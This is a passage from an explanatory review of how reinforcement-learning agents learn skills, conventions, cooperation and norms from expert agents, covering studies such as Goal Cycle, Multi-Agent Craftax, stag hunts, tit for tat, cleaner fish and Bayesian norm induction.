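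Both this study and the one with volunteers paired one learner with one demonstrator. *A Cognitive Computational Approach to Social and Collective Decision-Making*, a review, lists the two rules' effects on whole groups as a topic for further research. In the orchard, a newcomer with decision biasing might stay out of sparse patches only because the residents it followed did so. With value shaping, it would still place a higher value on turning away from sparse patches after the residents left. But that value estimates the newcomer's own reward, so experience would correct it if picking the last apples brought more reward.

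### Learning to remember a demonstration

Keßler and colleagues gave their novices a copying rule. Bhoopchand and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning to train an agent that could watch an unfamiliar demonstration and repeat it later in the same episode. Training adjusts the weights of the agent's neural network over many episodes, but the weights stay fixed during a test, so the agent has to hold anything it learns from the expert in its memory, a recurrent layer of 512 units.

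In the three-dimensional version of Goal Cycle, an agent gets +1 for a correct goal and −1 for a wrong one. The scripted expert knows the correct order. Following that order in reverse is also rewarded, so an agent that guesses an order at random has a one in three chance of being right with four goals and one in twelve with five.

Memory was essential, as the agent scored zero when the researchers replaced its recurrent layer with one that kept nothing from earlier moments. It also scored zero without the extra loss that made the network track the expert's position. Training also used expert dropout, in which the expert could switch between visible and hidden at each step of an episode. An agent that merely follows stops collecting reward whenever the expert disappears, so dropout rewards remembering the route.

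The agent also needed varied tasks, since with only one it could memorise a route and ignore the expert. The software therefore changed the size of the world, the roughness of the ground, the obstacles and the expert's speed. It widened the range of each feature when the agent was learning well from the expert and narrowed it when the agent was struggling. In complex worlds, agents trained this way did better than those that faced the full range of difficulty from the start.

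To test recall, the researchers let the expert demonstrate for 900 steps and then removed it, leaving the agent in the same world. The agent continued to visit the goals in the right order and score well for several more periods of 900 steps, although no training episode had lasted longer than 1,800. An agent trained with the expert always present, much like the novices in the original Goal Cycle experiment, could not continue to do this alone. The results were similar when the demonstration was a recording of a human player.

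The agent could have scored highly after the expert left by using skills it already had. Because each order of the goals earns reward in both directions, the researchers tested this by having the expert demonstrate one direction in one episode and the opposite direction in another. In 1,000 trials, every complete cycle the agent made went in the direction it had been shown. This is strong evidence that the agent was using the demonstration, but it may have remembered either a path through the landscape or the order of the goals. Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest moving the goals when the expert leaves to find out which.

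The agent copied bad demonstrations just as faithfully. When the expert showed a wrong order and then left, the agent kept repeating it despite the penalties. It had trained only with near-perfect experts, so training had given it no reason to ignore one. An agent like this might also keep up a cooperative behaviour that reduced its reward, at least for the rest of the episode. But its weights would be fixed during that time, and the harder test of stable cooperation is whether the behaviour survives further training.

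*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) reports a test of that kind on learned conduct rather than navigation. After a social phase, the learners received further training that favoured a different action. Some networks that trained only on the new experience went from violating the learned conduct less than 1% of the time to more than 99% of the time, after meeting each situation no more than five times. A network that also kept training on its earlier experience hardly ever violated it. Whether a lesson lasts can therefore depend on continued rehearsal as well as on how thoroughly the learner first learned it.

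Bhoopchand and colleagues say their method assumes that episodes are short, a first reward is easy to find, all the goals are visible, and no action has irreversible effects. The orchard breaks the last assumption, because a patch that loses its final apple never recovers. A novice there could do permanent damage before it had seen enough of the experts to learn how to avoid it.

### The cultural transmission score

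To measure how much an agent gains from an expert, Bhoopchand and colleagues test the same trained agent three times: with the expert present throughout, with the expert present for the first half of the episode, and without the expert. Call the agent's scores $A_{\text{full}}$, $A_{\text{half}}$ and $A_{\text{solo}}$, and the expert's own score *E*. The cultural transmission score is

$$\text{CT} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(A_{\text{half}} + A_{\text{full}}\right) - A_{\text{solo}}}{E}.$$

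Suppose the expert earns 20. An agent that follows perfectly but remembers nothing would earn 20 with the expert, 10 when the expert leaves halfway, and 0 alone. The first two results average 15, so its cultural transmission score is (15 − 0)/20 = 0.75. An agent that also remembered everything would score 1, and one that ignored the expert would score about 0.

Intermediate scores are harder to interpret. An agent that earned 18, 16 and 2 in the same three tests would also get 0.75, although it follows less accurately and remembers far more. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data*, the preprint of the study, acknowledges that the score cannot separate these cases well, so the researchers tested recall separately. Their best agent reached 0.85 on unfamiliar four-goal tasks with recorded human demonstrations. All the recordings came from one member of the research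 team, so this result is weak evidence of how the agent would cope with other people.

A score near zero is also ambiguous, because it can mean either that the agent learned nothing from the expert or that it no longer needs the expert. When the researchers trained an agent on a single simple kind of world, its cultural transmission score rose to 0.75 as it learned to follow and approached 1 as it learned to remember. The score then fell back towards 0 while the agent's rewards continued to rise, because the agent had learned to find the order of the goals by trial and error. It did slightly better than the expert, which wasted time by going through the centre of each goal when a touch was enough. Agents trained without an expert never learned to experiment in this way.

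### A test with little to transmit

Ye and colleagues used the same formula in Multi-Agent Craftax, their Minecraft-like game. An agent gets a point for each of 22 achievements, such as collecting wood, placing a crafting table or making an iron pickaxe, and a small reward or penalty when its health changes. In the comparison of visible and hidden experts described earlier, some novices also had an auxiliary loss for predicting other agents. The table gives the mean number of achievements per episode, with the reported margins of error.

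| What the novice could see | No auxiliary loss | With auxiliary loss |
|---|---|---|
| Experts never visible | 15.44 ± 1.28 | not reported |
| Experts visible throughout | 14.44 ± 1.37 | 15.44 ± 1.35 |
| Experts visible for 50 steps | 14.68 ± 1.31 | 15.12 ± 1.29 |
| The expert's own result | 15.84 ± 1.78 | |

The cultural transmission score was −0.056 ± 0.083 without the auxiliary loss and −0.010 ± 0.080 with it. Ye and colleagues conclude that existing methods give agents little ability to learn from others in this environment.

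The results don't support so general a conclusion. The expert completed only 0.40 more achievements than a novice that never saw it. A novice that learned everything the expert could do, and kept all of it after the expert disappeared from view, would have had a cultural transmission score of 0.40/15.84, or about 0.025. The margin of error is more than three times as large, so the experiment could not have distinguished a novice that matched its expert from one that learned nothing from it. To get a clearly positive score, a novice would have had to beat the expert, as most of the successful novices did in Goal Cycle.

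A better expert would make the test fairer. Ye and colleagues mention an agent that completed about 90% of the achievements in the single-player game, or roughly 19.8, after a billion steps of training, ten times as many steps as in their own runs. If novices learned to match this expert, and novices without one still reached 15.44, the cultural transmission score would be about 0.22, well outside the present margin of error. The researchers could also compare how quickly the novices improved, because a novice that reached 15 achievements sooner with an expert's help could have the same score at the end of training as one that learned alone.

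The score also means something different here, because Bhoopchand and colleagues put one trained agent through all three tests, whereas Ye and colleagues trained a separate agent for each condition. Ye and colleagues' comparison therefore includes any lasting benefit from training near an expert and any chance differences between training runs.

Another explanation from Ye and colleagues is that agents were seldom close enough to see one another. Each agent sees only an area of 7 by 9 squares, and agents that learned together did not stay near each other without a bonus for doing so. With the bonus, they spent more time in view but received less reward from the game itself, probably because they explored less and gathered fewer resources. The auxiliary loss can't help much in these conditions. In the runs with experts, it covered only other agents and not the novice's surroundings, so it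 provided no training signal when nobody was in view.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the small gap between expert and novice. The proximity measurements come from agents that were all learning together, not from the runs with experts. A novice gains little by staying near another beginner, and might have had more reason to stay near an agent that was visibly better at the game.

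### Benefits of company without copying

The agents in Multi-Agent Craftax did benefit from one another in a different way. Agents that learned in groups of four had similar total scores to agents that learned alone, but they were more likely to reach some of the harder achievements, such as placing a furnace or collecting coal. Ye and colleagues attribute this to shared tools. A crafting table stays where it was built, and any agent that finds it can make a pickaxe there without first gathering the wood for a table. As noted earlier, agents used their own table less than 10% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if they had picked among the four builders' tables at random.

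A builder changes the world, so a later visitor finds it easier to make progress by trial and error, even without having watched the builder. Other agents can also make progress harder. In *Multi-Agent Craftax*, Al Omari, Matthews and colleagues (2025) built a separate environment from a larger edition of the same game and found that the return per agent fell as they added agents. The fall was smaller when each agent had its own reward, but agents still collected less food, water and stone in larger groups, which suggests that they were competing for resources.

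The builder earns a point for placing its first table and usually loses nothing when others use it, so sharing a table is not evidence of cooperation in a social dilemma either. When Ye and colleagues gave every agent the group's total reward instead of its own, the agents stayed closer together but completed fewer achievements. In Guo and colleagues' orchard, a common reward had greatly raised returns by removing each agent's incentive to strip patches. Craftax had much less conflict between agents' interests to remove, so the common reward probably mainly made it harder for each agent to learn which of its own actions had earned the reward.

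## When copied cooperation survives the learner's own incentives

The novices in the navigation experiments had no reason to abandon what they learned from experts, because it raised their own reward. A newcomer to the orchard may have a reason to stop cooperating, so whether copied cooperation lasts depends on the learner's payoffs after copying. The stag hunt and the prisoner's dilemma are simple enough to work out exactly when it lasts. In this section, experts are agents that already cooperate or follow a rule about when to cooperate, and most of the evidence concerns cooperation rather than skill.

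### A stag hunt with some reliable partners

Suppose a novice meets a new partner in every round of the stag hunt. Early in training, the other novices act more or less at random. Hunting stag gives a reward of 4 if the partner also hunts stag and 0 otherwise, so it averages 2, while hunting hare always gives 3. The novice therefore learns to hunt hare. The others learn the same thing, which makes stag an even worse choice.

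Now let a share *q* of the partners be experts that always hunt stag, while the rest still choose at random. The novice meets a stag hunter with probability

$$q + \frac{1-q}{2} = \frac{1+q}{2},$$

and hunting stag earns 2(1 + *q*) on average. This exceeds 3 once *q* is above one half. If experts make up 60% of the partners, for example, stag earns 3.2. The novice does not need to imitate anyone, or even to recognise an expert, because its own rewards lead it to stag. Timing matters, though. If the other novices have already settled on hare, the novice meets a stag hunter only with probability *q*, and experts must make up more than three quarters of its partners.

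The experts can leave once the novices all hunt stag, because any novice that then switches to hare cuts its payoff from 4 to 3. Occasional random actions do not change this. Geng and colleagues give a stability condition for a Q-learner that plays against a copy of itself and acts at random at a fixed rate. With the payoffs used here, hunting stag is stable as long as that rate is below one half. Hunting hare is stable however often the learner acts at random, so if the experts leave too early, the group may return to hunting hare. To prevent this, more than half of the group must be hunting stag when the experts leave, assuming the novices that have not yet learned to do so still act at random.

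Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, describes a game in which random partners do even more damage, although the two agents share every reward. Each gets 10 if both choose action A, 6 if both choose B and 4 if both choose C. Each loses 20 if one chooses A and the other B, and any other mismatch gives both 0. Against a partner that acts at random, A earns −3.33 on average, B −4.67 and C 1.33. Independent learners therefore tend to settle on C, the worst of the three stable outcomes. If experts that always chose A replaced more than about 32% of the random partners, A would be the best choice.

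### A prisoner's dilemma with an imitation term

Suppose a developer wants a novice to cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with partners that always do so, although defecting pays 5 instead of 3. The developer adds an imitation term λ log *p* to the novice's objective. Here *p* is the probability that the novice cooperates, and λ sets the weight of the term. The logarithm is zero when *p* is 1 and falls without limit as *p* approaches 0, so the term penalises any departure from what the experts do. The novice now maximises

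$$3p + 5(1-p) + \lambda \log p = 5 - 2p + \lambda \log p.$$

The slope of this expression is −2 + λ/*p*, which is zero at *p* = λ/2. The novice settles there, or at 1 if λ is 2 or more. With λ at 1, it cooperates half the time. When the developer removes the term, only 5 − 2*p* remains, and the best choice of *p* is zero. Phasing the term out slowly leads to the same result, because *p* falls to zero as λ does.

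The 2 in λ/2 is what the novice gains by defecting against a cooperator. Against a defector it gains only 1 by defecting, so the same term would hold *p* at λ. A novice that trained only with defectors would therefore cooperate more than one that trained only with cooperative experts, which is the opposite of what a conditional cooperator does.

In the stag hunt, a temporary imitation term can have a permanent effect if it is strong enough. Suppose two novices start by hunting stag half the time, and each repeatedly chooses its best *p* given the other's current *p*. With λ at 0.6, both move from 0.5 to 0.6 and then to 1. The developer can then remove the term, because each novice does better by hunting stag when the other does. With λ at 0.4, both fall from 0.5 to 0.4, then to 0.29, and settle near 0.17. In the prisoner's dilemma, a λ of 0.6 yields a cooperation probability of 0.3 with cooperative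 experts, and the developer has to keep the term permanently to maintain it. The term is then effectively a change in the learner's reward, like a penalty that an agent attaches to violating a norm.

### A repeated dilemma with a partner that retaliates

Tit for tat cooperates in the first round and afterwards repeats its partner's previous move. Suppose the expert plays this strategy in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. If the novice defects once, it earns 5 instead of 3, a gain of 2. The expert defects in the next round, and a novice that has gone back to cooperating gets 0 instead of 3. After that, both cooperate as before. The loss comes one round later than the gain, so with discount factor γ a single defection does not pay if

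$$3\gamma \ge 2, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad \gamma \ge \tfrac{2}{3}.$$

Garrido-Merchán reaches the same threshold by comparing longer plans. Constant cooperation is worth 3/(1 − γ) in total. A novice that always defects earns 5 once and 1 from then on, which is worse than cooperating when γ is above one half. Alternating between defection and cooperation exploits the expert better, earning 5 in every other round and 0 in the rest. Its total is 5/(1 − γ²), which is more than constant cooperation earns whenever γ is below two thirds.

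| Reply to tit for tat | Total at γ = 0.6 | Total at γ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 7.50 | 15.00 |
| Always defect | 6.50 | 9.00 |
| Alternate, starting with defection | 7.81 | 13.89 |

The trigger strategy described earlier needed a discount factor of only one half because it punishes a defection in every later round. Tit for tat punishes for only one round, so the novice has to give that round more weight.

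The novice can find its best reply by trial and error, without imitating the expert. Garrido-Merchán points out that a fixed tit-for-tat partner is an environment with two states, one in which the partner will cooperate next and one in which it will defect. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) describes cooperating at every step as the best reply to tit for tat. This is correct if the game is likely to continue for long enough, but at a discount factor of 0.6 a learner would do better by alternating between defection and cooperation. The paper also notes that an expert that always cooperates gives the novice no incentive to cooperate.

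In a grid world, an expert may also need time to notice a defection and respond. If the response comes *k* steps later and the gain and loss stay the same size, it deters defection only if 3γ<sup>*k*</sup> is at least 2. With Leibo and colleagues' default discount factor of 0.99, the expert has about 40 steps to respond.

Cooperation learned from such a partner may not last once the partner is gone. Against tit for tat, a novice that always cooperates earns the same reward as one that plays tit for tat, so its rewards don't favor learning to retaliate. If two novices that always cooperate are left with each other, each can gain by defecting. For cooperation to last without the expert, the remaining agents must also retaliate against defection.

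### Model, selector or partner

These cases suggest three roles for an expert. As a model, like the experts in Goal Cycle, it shows the novice how to do something or what happens to those who do it. The novice uses this information if doing so increases its own reward. As a selector, an expert steers learners toward one of several stable outcomes, as the committed stag hunters do. As a partner, it changes which actions are rewarding by responding to the novice, as tit for tat does. An expert can fill more than one role, but in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma it can only be a model, because there is only one stable outcome and no later round in which to respond.

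### Selecting a group's convention

The best evidence for experts as selectors comes from *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play* (Lerer and Peysakhovich, 2018). In the paper, a convention is one of several stable outcomes of a coordination game, such as driving on the left. Agents trained together in simulation through self-play usually settle on a convention, but it may not be the one an existing group follows. An agent trained this way can do well with its training partners and badly with the group it later joins.

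Their method gives the learners a small sample of situations the group faced and the actions its members took in them. During self-play, each agent maximises its own reward plus λ times the log-probability of the sampled actions, with λ set to 1. As in strict imitation learning, the developer needs a record of the experts' actions, but it can be much shorter because the agents learn the rest of the policy by trial and error.

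In a traffic game, ten agents on a grid earned 1 point for each destination they reached and lost 5 for hitting one another. Over 20 training runs, some groups learned to drive on the left and others on the right. Twenty observations, two for each agent, were enough for learners to adopt the convention of the group they were about to join. Learners that only copied the same 20 observations did not become competent drivers.

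A second game required a speaker to tell a listener which of three landmarks to approach, using one of 20 symbols. There are 6,840 ways to assign a different symbol to each landmark, so a speaker and listener from separately trained pairs could not understand each other. Copying alone worked for the speaker, which only had to match each landmark to a symbol. It failed for the listener, which also had to navigate to the landmark, but copying combined with self-play worked.

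In both games one convention was as good as another, so the experts only had to show which one was in use. The third game was a stag hunt on an 8-by-8 grid. A plant was worth 1 point to the agent that stepped on it, and the stag was worth 5 to each agent if both stepped on it at once. Because two agents trained by self-play alone never learned to hunt together in any run, Lerer and Peysakhovich produced the expert hunters by changing the payoffs, so that plants were worth nothing and reaching the stag alone earned 0.1. They then trained new agents with the original payoffs and a moderate number of observations of these hunters. The new agents often learned to hunt, and earned almost as much with a hunting partner as expert hunters earned with each other.

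This is evidence about cooperation, but only in a game where nobody gains by abandoning a partner that hunts. The imitation term also stayed in place throughout training, and the agents did not continue learning after they joined their partners. So the experiment does not directly test whether they would have kept hunting, although the payoffs suggest that they would.

Lerer and Peysakhovich also prove a result for a simpler learning rule, in which two agents take turns switching to their best reply and observations only set their starting policies. The proof assumes that when one agent moves closer to a convention, its partner's best reply moves closer too, or at least no further away. Under this condition, observations can only enlarge the set of starting points that lead to the group's convention. Observations cannot create a new stable outcome, because they do not change the game.

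An imitation term that stays in place can create a stable outcome that would not exist without it. In an example from Lerer and Peysakhovich, five agents each choose A or B and earn a point for every other agent that makes the same choice. If training forces one agent to choose A, an outcome in which the other four choose B becomes stable, even though the lone agent would prefer to switch. Lerer and Peysakhovich suggest preventing this by reducing the term's weight, λ, to zero during training, but they found that a constant λ did no visible harm in their three games. In the prisoner's dilemma, the partial cooperation at *p* = λ/2 also exists only because of the term, so reducing λ to zero would remove it. Lerer and Peysakhovich limit their claims to situations in which agents have no incentive to deviate from cooperation.

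Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, applied the idea to simulated driving on a much larger scale. They first trained a policy to copy recorded human drivers, then trained a second policy by self-play. The second policy gained 1 for reaching a destination, lost 1 for a collision or for leaving the road, and received a penalty for departing from the first policy. If the human drivers always cooperated, this penalty would reduce to the λ log *p* term above.

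The researchers tested each policy among vehicles and pedestrians that followed recorded human movements. With 30 minutes of human data, the policy caused a collision in 0.7% of tests, compared with 2.1% for self-play without human data. The best policy that relied mainly on imitation trained on 52 days of recordings and caused a collision in 1.6% of tests. Ten minutes of data reduced the collisions that the policy caused from 2.1% to 1.4% but raised collisions of all kinds from 2.7% to 3.9%. The recorded road users could not react to the policy, so the tests measured how well it fits in with human habits, not how people would respond to it.

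The human drivers' role is harder to determine. In one example from the study, the policy without human data squeezed through narrow gaps, while the policy with human data waited for vehicles to pass. Waiting may be part of a convention that benefits the driver who follows it, or it may be a courtesy that delays the driver. The penalty remained throughout training, so the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Training the policy further without the penalty would help to settle this.

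### Tit-for-tat players among Q-learners

Sheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Catalytic evolution of cooperation in a population with behavioural bimodality*, studied experts as partners. They simulated 10,000 players on a square lattice, each playing a prisoner's dilemma with its four neighbours. Some players were Q-learners that could see their own last move and how many neighbours had cooperated. The others followed a loose version of tit for tat, in which each player copied the last move of one randomly chosen neighbour every round and played it against all four. These players are experts only in that they already follow a reciprocal rule, since half of them began by defecting.

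Q-learners by themselves cooperated about 29% of the time. Tit-for-tat players by themselves stayed near their starting level of 50%, because they could only repeat one another's moves. In an equal mix of the two, cooperation rose to about 86%. Q-learners with no tit-for-tat neighbours came to prefer defection in every situation, while those with two or more came to prefer cooperation in every situation.

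A rough calculation gives the same threshold. In the main simulations, a player gained 0.1 from each neighbour by defecting, or 0.4 in total, and lost 1.1 when a neighbour switched from cooperating to defecting. Each tit-for-tat neighbour had a one in four chance of copying the player's defection, so the expected loss in the next round was 0.275 per neighbour, or about 0.25 at the discount factor of 0.9. A defector therefore expects to lose more than the 0.4 it gains only if it has at least two such neighbours. The calculation ignores later rounds, in which the defection can spread further.

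The Q-learners learned that cooperating with the tit-for-tat players increased their own rewards, rather than imitating those players. The tit-for-tat players then returned their cooperation and spread it to one another. Adding very few Q-learners to a population of tit-for-tat players brought it close to full cooperation. The Q-learners in the equal mixture also became conditional cooperators. On average, they strongly preferred to cooperate when all four neighbours had cooperated and to defect when all four had defected.

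In another version, every player switched at random between the two rules from round to round. Cooperation came close to 100% over a wide range of mixtures, then began to fluctuate. Random exploration showed some players that defection paid in the short run, and clusters of defectors grew. Retaliation then lowered the defectors' rewards until they went back to cooperating, and this cycle repeated as the players kept learning. Sheng and colleagues did not test what happens when the tit-for-tat players are removed after the Q-learners have learned to cooperate. Cooperation would probably decline, since Q-learners without such neighbours preferred to defect.

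Trial and error can produce cooperation in this game without a fixed reciprocal partner. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (Zheng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which two Q-learners reached high cooperation when they changed their estimates slowly and gave future rewards a lot of weight. They learned to repeat a move that had worked and change one that had not. The Q-learners on the lattice also had a low learning rate and a high discount factor, but they cooperated only 29% of the time without tit-for-tat neighbours. Success in pairs therefore does not necessarily carry over to larger groups.

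### What juvenile cleaner fish learned from adults

A novice might also learn about retaliation by watching it happen to someone else. Truskanov, Emery and Bshary (2020), in *Juvenile cleaner fish can socially learn the consequences of cheating*, tested this with cleaner wrasse, small reef fish that eat parasites off larger "client" fish. The cleaners would rather eat the client's protective mucus, which harms the client. Clients respond to this cheating by swimming away or chasing the cleaner.

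The researchers used plastic plates to represent clients, prawn to represent mucus, and a less tasty flake mixture to represent parasites. In the first experiment, each plate held three pieces of each food, and the experimenter removed it as soon as a fish ate prawn. A fish that ate prawn first got one piece of food, while one that finished the flakes first got four. Restraint was therefore in the fish's own interest, as it is for a patient player facing tit for tat.

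Ten juveniles watched an adult feed from such plates 14 times. Ten others saw the plates come and go for the same lengths of time, but a barrier kept the adult from feeding. All the juveniles then fed from the plates in 15 trials. The researchers counted how many flakes each fish ate before its first prawn and subtracted the number they expected based on its earlier preferences. The juveniles that had watched an adult feed scored about 0.34 flakes per plate higher. The difference was large relative to the variation between fish, though the sample was small. Both groups could also learn from their own mistakes during the trials, but this did not erase the observers' advantage.

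The juveniles do not seem to have copied the adults. Those that had watched an adult eat more flakes did not eat more flakes themselves, although ten fish are too few to rule out a modest effect. In a separate experiment, 19 juveniles watched adults favour plates of one colour. Colour made no difference to the juveniles' own food, and they did not adopt the preference. In the first experiment, the juveniles apparently learned that a plate is removed when a fish eats prawn. They could learn this as well from an adult that cheated and lost its meal as from a restrained one, and perhaps better.

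Juveniles can also use this ability to cheat. In the remaining experiment, they watched adults feed from one kind of plate that did not react when the adults ate prawn and another that fled or chased them. Given a choice, the juveniles preferred the plate that did not react. Truskanov and colleagues conclude that the payoffs determine whether observation leads to cooperation or to cheating. In this study, the juveniles learned by watching the adults, and the plates served as the retaliating partner. The result suggests that a novice could learn to cooperate with a tit-for-tat expert by watching it retaliate against another agent, provided the novice cannot switch to a more tolerant partner.

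### Cooperative experts in Clean Up and Commons Harvest

The obvious next step would be to place cooperative experts among self-interested novices in a sequential social dilemma. A limited search found no experiment from 2025 or 2026 that does this in Clean Up or Commons Harvest, though one may exist. Recent work on these environments more often changes the agents' objectives. *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026) adds social terms to the learning updates of agents that cannot observe one another's rewards. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) adds preferences for altruism and fairness. In its version of the orchard, the group's reward under two comparison methods peaked and then fell well below that level, while agents with the added preferences improved slowly and ended near the same peak.

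Clean Up is a poor environment for an expert that can only set an example. *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game* (2025) summarises earlier experiments by Hughes and colleagues with groups that mixed cooperating and defecting agents. An agent grouped with four cooperators earned more by defecting than by cooperating, so a novice that joined four dedicated cleaners would gain by leaving the cleaning to them. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) found a similar pattern among agents controlled by language models, with no designated experts. For nearly every model, fewer agents cleaned as the trials went on, and one agent explained, "I can rely on other agents' cleanup while focusing on harvesting."

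Copied cooperation may be more likely to survive in the orchard. In the version Guo and colleagues measured, an agent did better by cooperating if all the others cooperated, so six residents that harvest sustainably might be enough to teach a seventh agent to do the same, and it would then have reason to continue. Researchers could test this by training a novice among such residents, replacing the residents one at a time with more novices, and continuing to train all of them on their own rewards. In Clean Up, cooperation should not survive this procedure if the experts clean unconditionally.

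Experts in Clean Up could try to act as partners by cleaning only when others do. This is harder than playing tit for tat with one partner, because an expert that stops cleaning in response to a free rider also leaves fewer apples for the other cleaners. Agents that see only part of the grid may also misjudge who has been cleaning. Garrido-Merchán notes that when agents get only a noisy signal of one another's actions, any rule for punishing defection will sometimes punish an innocent partner. An expert that could penalise a single agent, as with the beam in Perolat and colleagues' orchard, could avoid harming the whole group, but it would still have to identify the free rider.

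## Inferring a norm from the behaviour of those who follow it

A newcomer sees the orchard's residents turn away from a thin patch. They may have a rule against emptying patches, the patch may belong to another agent, or they may just have been going somewhere else. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, built a learner that weighs such explanations with Bayes' rule. It starts with a list of possible norms, assumes that the whole group follows the same ones, and updates its confidence in each as it watches.

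The experts in this work are agents that already follow a set of norms. Several of these norms require an agent to give up apples or do unrewarded work, so the results are evidence about cooperation. But because every agent also has a built-in motive to comply, the experiments mainly test whether a novice can work out what the norms are, not whether it would follow them if apples were its only incentive.

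### From candidate rules to a plan

A norm here is a function ν that takes an agent's history of situations and actions and returns 0 if the agent complied and 1 if it broke the norm. Prohibitions forbid certain moves at all times, such as moving onto a square with an apple that has fewer than three apples around it. Obligations have a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For example, once the river is more than 30% dirty, an agent that looks like a cleaner must clean it within 20 steps. The 68 candidate norms combine features that the agents can observe with numerical thresholds. They include useful norms and odd ones, such as "don't move when facing east".

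A norm-augmented Markov game is a Markov game in which each agent also has beliefs about which norms the group follows and a cost $C_i(\nu)$ for breaking each one. Agent *i* maximises its ordinary reward minus the expected cost of its violations:

$$R'_i = R_i - \sum_{\nu} P_i(\nu \mid h)\,C_i(\nu)\,\nu(h).$$

The sum runs over all the candidates, *h* is the agent's history including its latest move, and $P_i(\nu \mid h)$ is its belief that the group follows norm ν. Suppose an apple is worth 1, breaking a norm carries a penalty of 1, and the newcomer is 60% sure that a norm forbids taking the apple. The expected penalty is 0.6, so taking the apple is worth only 0.4 to the newcomer.

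After seeing the other agents' actions $a_{-i}$ in state *s*, the agent updates its beliefs:

$$P^{t+1}_i(N \mid h, s, a_{-i}) \propto \pi_{-i}(a_{-i} \mid h, s, N)\,P^t_i(N).$$

Here *N* is one possible set of norms from the list. The first factor on the right is the probability that the others would act this way if they all knew and followed the norms in *N*. Sixty-eight candidate norms can form about 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> sets, so the learner updates each norm separately, as if it were the only one in force.

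An agent uses one of two shortcuts to act on its uncertain beliefs about norms. With thresholding, it obeys only the norms it considers at least 95% likely. With sampling, it draws a set of norms at random according to its beliefs, obeys that set for 10 or 15 steps, and then draws again. The agent normally plans to collect apples while avoiding forbidden moves, but when something triggers an obligation, it plans to fulfil that instead.

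### What an observation is worth

Suppose the newcomer gives the norm "leave thin patches alone" a prior probability of 0.05, the value that Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan used for every candidate. Residents that reach a thin patch leave it alone with probability 0.95 if the norm holds and 0.5 if it doesn't. Each act of restraint then multiplies the odds in favour of the norm by 0.95/0.5 = 1.9, so after *n* of them the odds are

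$$\frac{0.05}{0.95} \times 1.9^n.$$

Five observations of restraint give odds of 1.30, or a belief of about 0.57, and eight give a belief of about 0.90. The newcomer needs ten to pass the threshold of 0.95. A violation multiplies the odds by 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, which cancels the evidence from between three and four acts of restraint.

The 0.5 in this example depends on what the residents would do without a norm. If they had no use for the apples, they would leave the patch alone anyway, and the newcomer would learn nothing about the norm by watching them. If they were hungry and standing beside the last apple, their restraint would be very hard to explain without a norm. The table shows the newcomer's belief after different numbers of observations.

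| Chance of restraint without the norm | 1 observation | 2 observations | 5 observations | 8 observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 (nothing to gain) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.57 | 0.90 |
| 0.05 (strong temptation) | 0.50 | 0.95 | above 0.99 | above 0.99 |

Acts against self-interest are therefore the informative ones. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses similar logic. It takes a demonstrator's reward as known and searches for the constraints that best explain the demonstrator's behaviour. Both methods require an accurate account of what the demonstrator wants. A newcomer that wrongly assumed the residents liked apples could mistake their indifference to apples for a taboo.

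Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner calculates these probabilities by planning from the other agents' point of view. It assumes that they choose each action with probability proportional to exp(*Q*), where *Q* is the action's total value, including any penalty for breaking the norm. In a simplified choice between leaving a forbidden apple and taking it for a gain of *g*, with a violation cost of *C*, an act of restraint multiplies the odds by

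$$\frac{1+e^{g}}{1+e^{g-C}}.$$

With the published values, 1 for an apple and 1 for a violation, this is 1.86, close to the 1.9 in the example. If the gain were 3, it would be 2.51. It can never exceed $e^C$, or about 2.72 here, so the newcomer would need six observations to reach the threshold however large the gain. The real planner looks further ahead, so its numbers differ, but the violation cost still gives the learner a reason to comply. Because the learner assumes that others face the same cost, it also affects how much the learner can infer from their restraint.

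### A novice among experienced agents

The test environment combines the orchard, the dirty river from Clean Up and marked territories, all adapted from the Melting Pot suite. Three experienced agents, with the roles of cleaner, farmer and "egalitarian", followed two prohibitions and three obligations. A novice with the egalitarian role joined them for 300 steps, and the researchers ran each condition 13 times.

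The novice became confident of most of the five norms within those 300 steps. The exception was the farmer's obligation to pay the cleaner in apples, for which the novice's average belief reached only 0.4. The farmer had to chase the cleaner around the map to pay, so it often failed, and the novice took those failures as evidence that the norm did not exist.

The novice also accepted many norms that nobody was following. By the end it had accepted 83% of the five real norms, but only 32% of the norms it accepted were real. These averages imply that it accepted about 13 norms, roughly nine of them wrong. Some of these errors are harmless, because a rule to clean the river at 30% dirt implies a rule to clean it at 40%. The novice counted both because it considered each norm separately. Other errors could matter more. The cleaner kept the river fairly clean, so the novice never saw anyone move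 when the river was more than 55% dirty, and it sometimes concluded that moving was forbidden at those levels. A novice that obeyed this rule would stand still when the river most needed cleaning.

Groups that followed all five norms collected more reward than groups without norms, and fewer of their apple fields dried up. However, three of the four agents had the norms from the start, so this is stronger evidence for the value of the norms than for the value of the novice's learning. Cleaning contributed more to the benefit than prohibitions on picking where apples were sparse. Those prohibitions had little effect, probably because the apples that agents gave up offset much of the gain from better regrowth.

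### Replacing the members, and starting without experts

To see whether norms could outlive their original followers, the researchers put six agents in the environment, two in each role, and gave only three of them the norms at first. When an agent's lifespan ended, a novice took over its role, starting with a belief of 0.05 in every norm. Agents passed on prohibitions even when they lived for only 50 steps, but did not reliably pass on obligations even when they lived for 600.

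The difference probably comes from how many examples a novice could see. All five other agents demonstrated a prohibition, but a new cleaner had only one other cleaner to watch. Every 10 steps, the agents also resampled the norms they would obey, so they sometimes abandoned an obligation halfway through. This left the next generation with even less to observe.

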